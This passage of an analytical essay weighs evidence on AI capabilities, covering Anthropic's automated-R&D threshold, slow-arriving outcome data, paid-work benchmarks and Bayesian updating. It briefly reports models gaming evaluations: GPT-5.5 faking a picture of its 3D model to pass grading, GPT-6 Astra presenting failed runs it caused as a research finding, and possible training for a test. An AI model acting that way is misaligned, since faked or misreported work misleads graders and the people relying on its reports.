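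METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read METR's larger assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

The published figures aren't enough to settle this. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's comparison period, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. But the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so even Tadepalli's 44% might satisfy it.

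In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Either observation or expectation is enough under the policy, but the announcement does not prove that today's models have doubled the pace of research.

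### Why outcomes give late warnings

An acceleration becomes visible in outcome data only after staff adopt a new model, their research leads to a better one, and the company trains and tests it. Reviewers then need scores from several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good result.

Suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year, and the pace suddenly doubles. Each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, and reviewers know the old trend exactly. They can reliably detect the change from a single new model only when that model scores 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points above the old trend, which takes nearly seven months. If the pace had risen by only 30%, it would take about 22 months. A modest early acceleration would therefore be the most useful warning but also the hardest to detect.

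The real delay was longer than seven months. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and METR published its assessment in November 2026. In that time, at 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would previously have made in two years. METR's review of the August report appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered.

Such delays become more dangerous if the acceleration feeds on itself. Cotra calculates that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. The extrapolation may well fail, since it assumes that ideas and chips keep pace, and METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. But if it were right, a warning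 that took as long as the last one would come after superintelligence had arrived.

After the February report, METR asked Anthropic for evidence that would change sooner. Code output, the time needed to set up an experiment, and the results of better staff surveys could all change before the next model is finished. But they are more indirect measures of the outcome that matters, as Kwa's calculation shows, so they will produce more false alarms. That may be acceptable for a warning that prompts closer inspection, but these measures would be a poor basis for claiming that research has doubled in speed.

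Declaring a threshold crossed based on expected progress avoids the delay, but outsiders can't check the expectation because Anthropic redacted its forecasts. The company could make its forecast testable without revealing its methods by publishing the pace of improvement it expects on a named index over the next six months, and the result that would show it was wrong.

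## Combining deployment data with benchmarks and controlled tests

Outcome data arrive months or years after a model's release, but researchers can run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, within days. Partly for this reason, OpenAI built *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, call adoption rates and GDP growth "lagging indicators" and set out to measure models' ability at paid work directly.

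Benchmark scores tend to overstate how useful a model will be at work, because benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and all the necessary information. Deployment data tend to understate what a model can do, because they also reflect everything around it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls the resulting gap a "productivity paradox" and gives three reasons for it: benchmark designers often set difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

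Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tasks for AI models, has some evidence of the third problem. It added new questions to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original and 60.5% on the extended version, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. The new questions may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why Opus lost about twice as many points as Sonnet when their original scores were nearly the same.

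Benchmark scores that overstate how well models do real work can still show how fast models are improving. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that models do worse in messy real work than in tests, but that this "messiness tax" may reduce the length of task they can handle by a constant factor. If the factor were four and that length doubled every six months, models would handle in real work the tasks they had handled in tests a year earlier. Nobody has shown that the factor is constant.

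### Three benchmarks of paid work

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks that use realistic professional tasks. The table combines this review with later scores.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 1,320 tasks written by experts in 44 occupations |
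| Typical output | Designs, videos, 3D models | Short written answers | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time a person needs | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's | An AI model applies a checklist | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74%, counting ties |
| Later best score | 15.8% (July 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026, version 1.1) | – |

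Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, its projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% at the benchmark's release and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

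Better test conditions account for some of that rise. The first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. But better models probably account for much of the rise too, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with much the same set-up as Fable 5, though it had a smaller budget.

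*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in messier conditions. Teams of professionals acted out 33 projects for five to ten days each, leaving an average of 166 files per project, and an agent has to find what it needs among them. The professionals also tried out draft tasks on leading models and made the tasks harder, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of a banker's ordinary tasks. The best score was 24% in January. Comparing it with September's 75.5% is risky because the benchmark had changed, and *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that scores from different tools and reasoning settings are not directly comparable.

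Even a perfect score on all three would not mean that AI could take over a profession. Brand and Burnham point out that each task is a single request, with no client to question and no company policies to remember. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change office jobs much as coding agents changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

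Much of a job also lies outside such tasks. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their professions. The rest went on things such as meetings and administration. If AI did all the core work instantly and nothing else changed, these professionals would finish their work 1.9 times as fast. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study in which GDPval, the broadest benchmark, covered 47.8% of all work activities.

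Benchmarks can also understate ability. Brand and Burnham suspect that the 79 special-purpose tools in APEX-Agents hinder the models. In GDPval, prompting GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly raised its win rate by five percentage points. Work that loses a comparison can still be useful, since experts most often rated GPT-5's losing entries "acceptable but subpar".

The grader can be wrong too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average matched human ratings of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge in APEX-Agents agreed with experts on 98.5% of its checklist items, but checking a stated fact is much easier than judging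 a 3D design.

### From a test score to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much time a GDPval score might save. An expert asks the model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task without AI and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as a person, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. If an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task without AI whenever that work isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

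| Work good enough | Speed-up with one try |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87 times |
| 28% | 1.0 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 times |
| 74% | 1.85 times |
| 100% | 3.6 times |

The two GPT rows are the published results, and the other rows come from the same formula, using GPT-5's speed. A model could improve from 0% to 28% without saving any time. Even if its output were perfect, the work would be only 3.6 times as fast if the expert still had to review it.

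These figures may be too low, because firms also review people's work, and an expert can often repair a draft instead of starting again. They may be too high where mistakes can do serious harm. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or roughly 2% of everything it produced, to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. A firm that can't accept such errors has to keep reviewing all the work.

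Consistency matters for the same reason. On the APEX-Agents benchmark, GPT-5.2 completed 40% of tasks at least once in eight tries, 23% on an average try and 11% on all eight. The 40% figure is the best guide to the model's capability, but a client who can't tell which of the eight answers is right gets little benefit from that capability.

*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions, shows how much a small difference in single-try accuracy can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 91% on a single try and GPT-6.2 Astra about 98%, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap grew to 29 points when a model had to get all 16 answers right within a group of related questions. If settling a claim took 16 such answers, Opus 5.5 would get about 63% of claims entirely right and GPT-6.2 Astra 92%. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores would expect much more similar results.

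Kelly and colleagues also looked at whether the failures had a common cause. On average, about half of a model's shortfall came from questions it got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, which suggests that it usually had the underlying skill. But the models did share some weaknesses. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. An office that tries a model on one example of a task therefore learns little about how the model will do on the next one.

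This can explain part of the gap between high scores and low returns, but probably less of it for ordinary office work than those numbers suggest. Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only groups. Individual human testers correctly answered 91% of the questions they tried, a lower share than the best models.

### Tests on an employer's own work

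Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong and colleagues found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work, but their output on every task would still have needed revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so small that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two newest models also fell short of the standard, although they lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

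Slow adoption can't explain these results, because the researchers gave the models the work and wanted them to succeed. The failures suggest that the models lack ability or reliability, at least on this organisation's tasks. But Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and staff now partly automate it. If researchers drop every task that a model learns to do well, the score can stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work. METR's second trial of programmers had a similar bias, because participants withheld the tasks on which AI helped most.

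Hong and colleagues expect a large economic effect once models reach the human standard on more tasks, but it may not appear as a sudden jump in the national figures. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement rather than abrupt jumps on a few tasks. If AI starts raising output on different tasks at different times, total output rises gradually.

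Deployment data from a market can look quite different from a benchmark built from the same market. The Remote Labor Index takes its projects from the freelance site Upwork. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, although a sixfold rise in the benchmark score might suggest that clients would spend less. Clients may be attempting bigger projects because of AI, or hiring people to do what models can't. We can't infer from their budgets how many of the benchmark's original 240 projects a model could complete.

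### Capabilities that leave almost no economic trace

Some impressive AI abilities would not show up in economic data even if everyone who needed them used them. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. If each problem would otherwise have taken a mathematician two years at $150,000 a year, the work was worth about $110 million, or 0.0004% of US GDP.

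Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed its AI's computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked treatment of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anyone who inferred from productivity statistics that models could do no original intellectual work would have been wrong.

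These results don't show that models can do an accountant's job, though. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate would be unacceptable in bookkeeping, but in mathematics one success can make up for many failures, especially when a computer can check the proof.

A model's ability also varies by subject. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Government tests have also found that recent models can break into well-protected computer networks, an ability that productivity figures would not reveal.

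A benchmark that weights subjects by their share of GDP can miss such abilities too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing subjects that way in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and biology, where they think the best models will matter most. This selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced abilities, but it makes the benchmark a poor way to estimate how much of the whole economy's work AI can do.

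### A worked update

The odds formula given at the start can combine these kinds of evidence. For example, someone might start at even odds on the claim that the best current models, with suitable tools and information, can do most routine office work to a professional standard. They then learn that national productivity is flat, that freelance clients who have tried a model still pay people for research and writing, and that a model has a high score on a test like GDPval. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

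| Evidence | Probability if capable | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Chance that models are capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1.00 | 50% |
| Flat national productivity | 81% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Clients still pay people | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 18% |
| High benchmark score | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.68 | 40% |

The clients' behaviour has the largest effect on the final answer, because freelance work meets many of the conditions that make a weak return informative. The national figure has almost no effect. The answer is also sensitive to how much someone trusts the benchmark. If the likelihood ratio for the high score were 10 instead of 3, the chance would be 69%.

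Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the models are capable. Suppose the same model also gets a high score on a second office benchmark. Treating this as independent evidence multiplies the odds by another 3 and raises the chance from 40% to 67%. But the developer may have trained the model on tasks that resemble both tests. The right ratio for the second score, E₂, has to take the first, E₁, into account:

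P(E₂ | E₁, capable) / P(E₂ | E₁, not capable)

If, after doing well on the first test, a capable model has an 80% chance of doing well on the second and an incapable model has a 64% chance, this ratio is only 1.25. The chance that the models are capable then rises to 46%, not 67%. If a good score on the first test guarantees a good score on the second whether or not the models are capable, the second score adds no evidence.

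Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different subjects. This may be because AI companies work on every subject before each release, or because one general ability raises all the scores. In either case, we usually learn much less from a tenth high score than from the first.

Weak results can share a cause too. If two groups of freelance clients independently went back to paying people, two likelihood ratios of 0.25 would cut the chance that AI can do the work from 40% to 4%. But if both groups had tried the same outdated model, the second result would add little evidence.

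Reliability creates a less obvious overlap, because it affects both benchmark scores and clients' decisions. Splitting "capable" into two hypotheses shows the overlap. The starting chances and the averages for capable models are the same as before.

| Hypothesis | Starting chance | Probability of a high score | Probability that clients still pay people | Chance after all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
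| Capable and reliable | 25% | 70% | 5% | 6% |
| Capable but unreliable | 25% | 50% | 35% | 31% |
| Not capable | 50% | 20% | 80% | 63% |

The total probability that the models are capable has fallen from 40% to 37%, because the models most likely to get a high score are also the least likely to disappoint clients. More importantly, the chance that they are capable and reliable has dropped from 25% to 6%, while the chance that they are capable but unreliable has risen. The most useful next step would be to run the same office tasks several times. A model that succeeds only sometimes probably belongs in the second row, and one that fails every time probably belongs in the third.

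### Evidence by type

The delays in this table are rough and run from a model's release to a usable result.

| Evidence | What a weak result shows | What a strong result shows | Main confounder | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with well-specified tasks | The model fails those tasks with those tools | It can do them when someone specifies them fully | Training for the test, or poor tools | Days to weeks |
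| Repeated tries at the same tasks | The model is inconsistent, or lacks some skills | Similar work may need less checking | Choice of questions | Days to weeks |
| Solution to an open research problem | Very little, since experts also fail | The model has that particular ability | Human help, or many failed attempts | Weeks to months |
| Test on an employer's own work | The model lacks ability, reliability or context for it | The employer can hand over those tasks | A small or unusual set of tasks | Weeks to months |
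| Randomised trial with workers | Those people gained little from that tool | AI helps with those tasks | Who takes part and which tasks they submit | Months to a year |
| Usage logs | People rarely use the model for that work | People find it worth using | Users choose the tasks | Days to months |
| Returns where few complements are needed | The model probably lacks ability or reliability | It is good enough for those buyers | Cost of checking | Months |
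| AI companies' revenue | Few buyers, or low prices | Customers expect to benefit | Prices, subsidies and accounting | Months |
| Research speed inside an AI developer | AI adds little, or chips are the bottleneck | AI may be speeding up research | More chips and staff, or new training methods | Months to a year |
| Company accounts and executive surveys | No large gain at current levels of use | The firm improved, perhaps because of AI | Reorganisation and changes in demand | One to several years |
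| National productivity | No large, widespread gain so far | Something raised productivity | Everything else that affects the economy | Several years |
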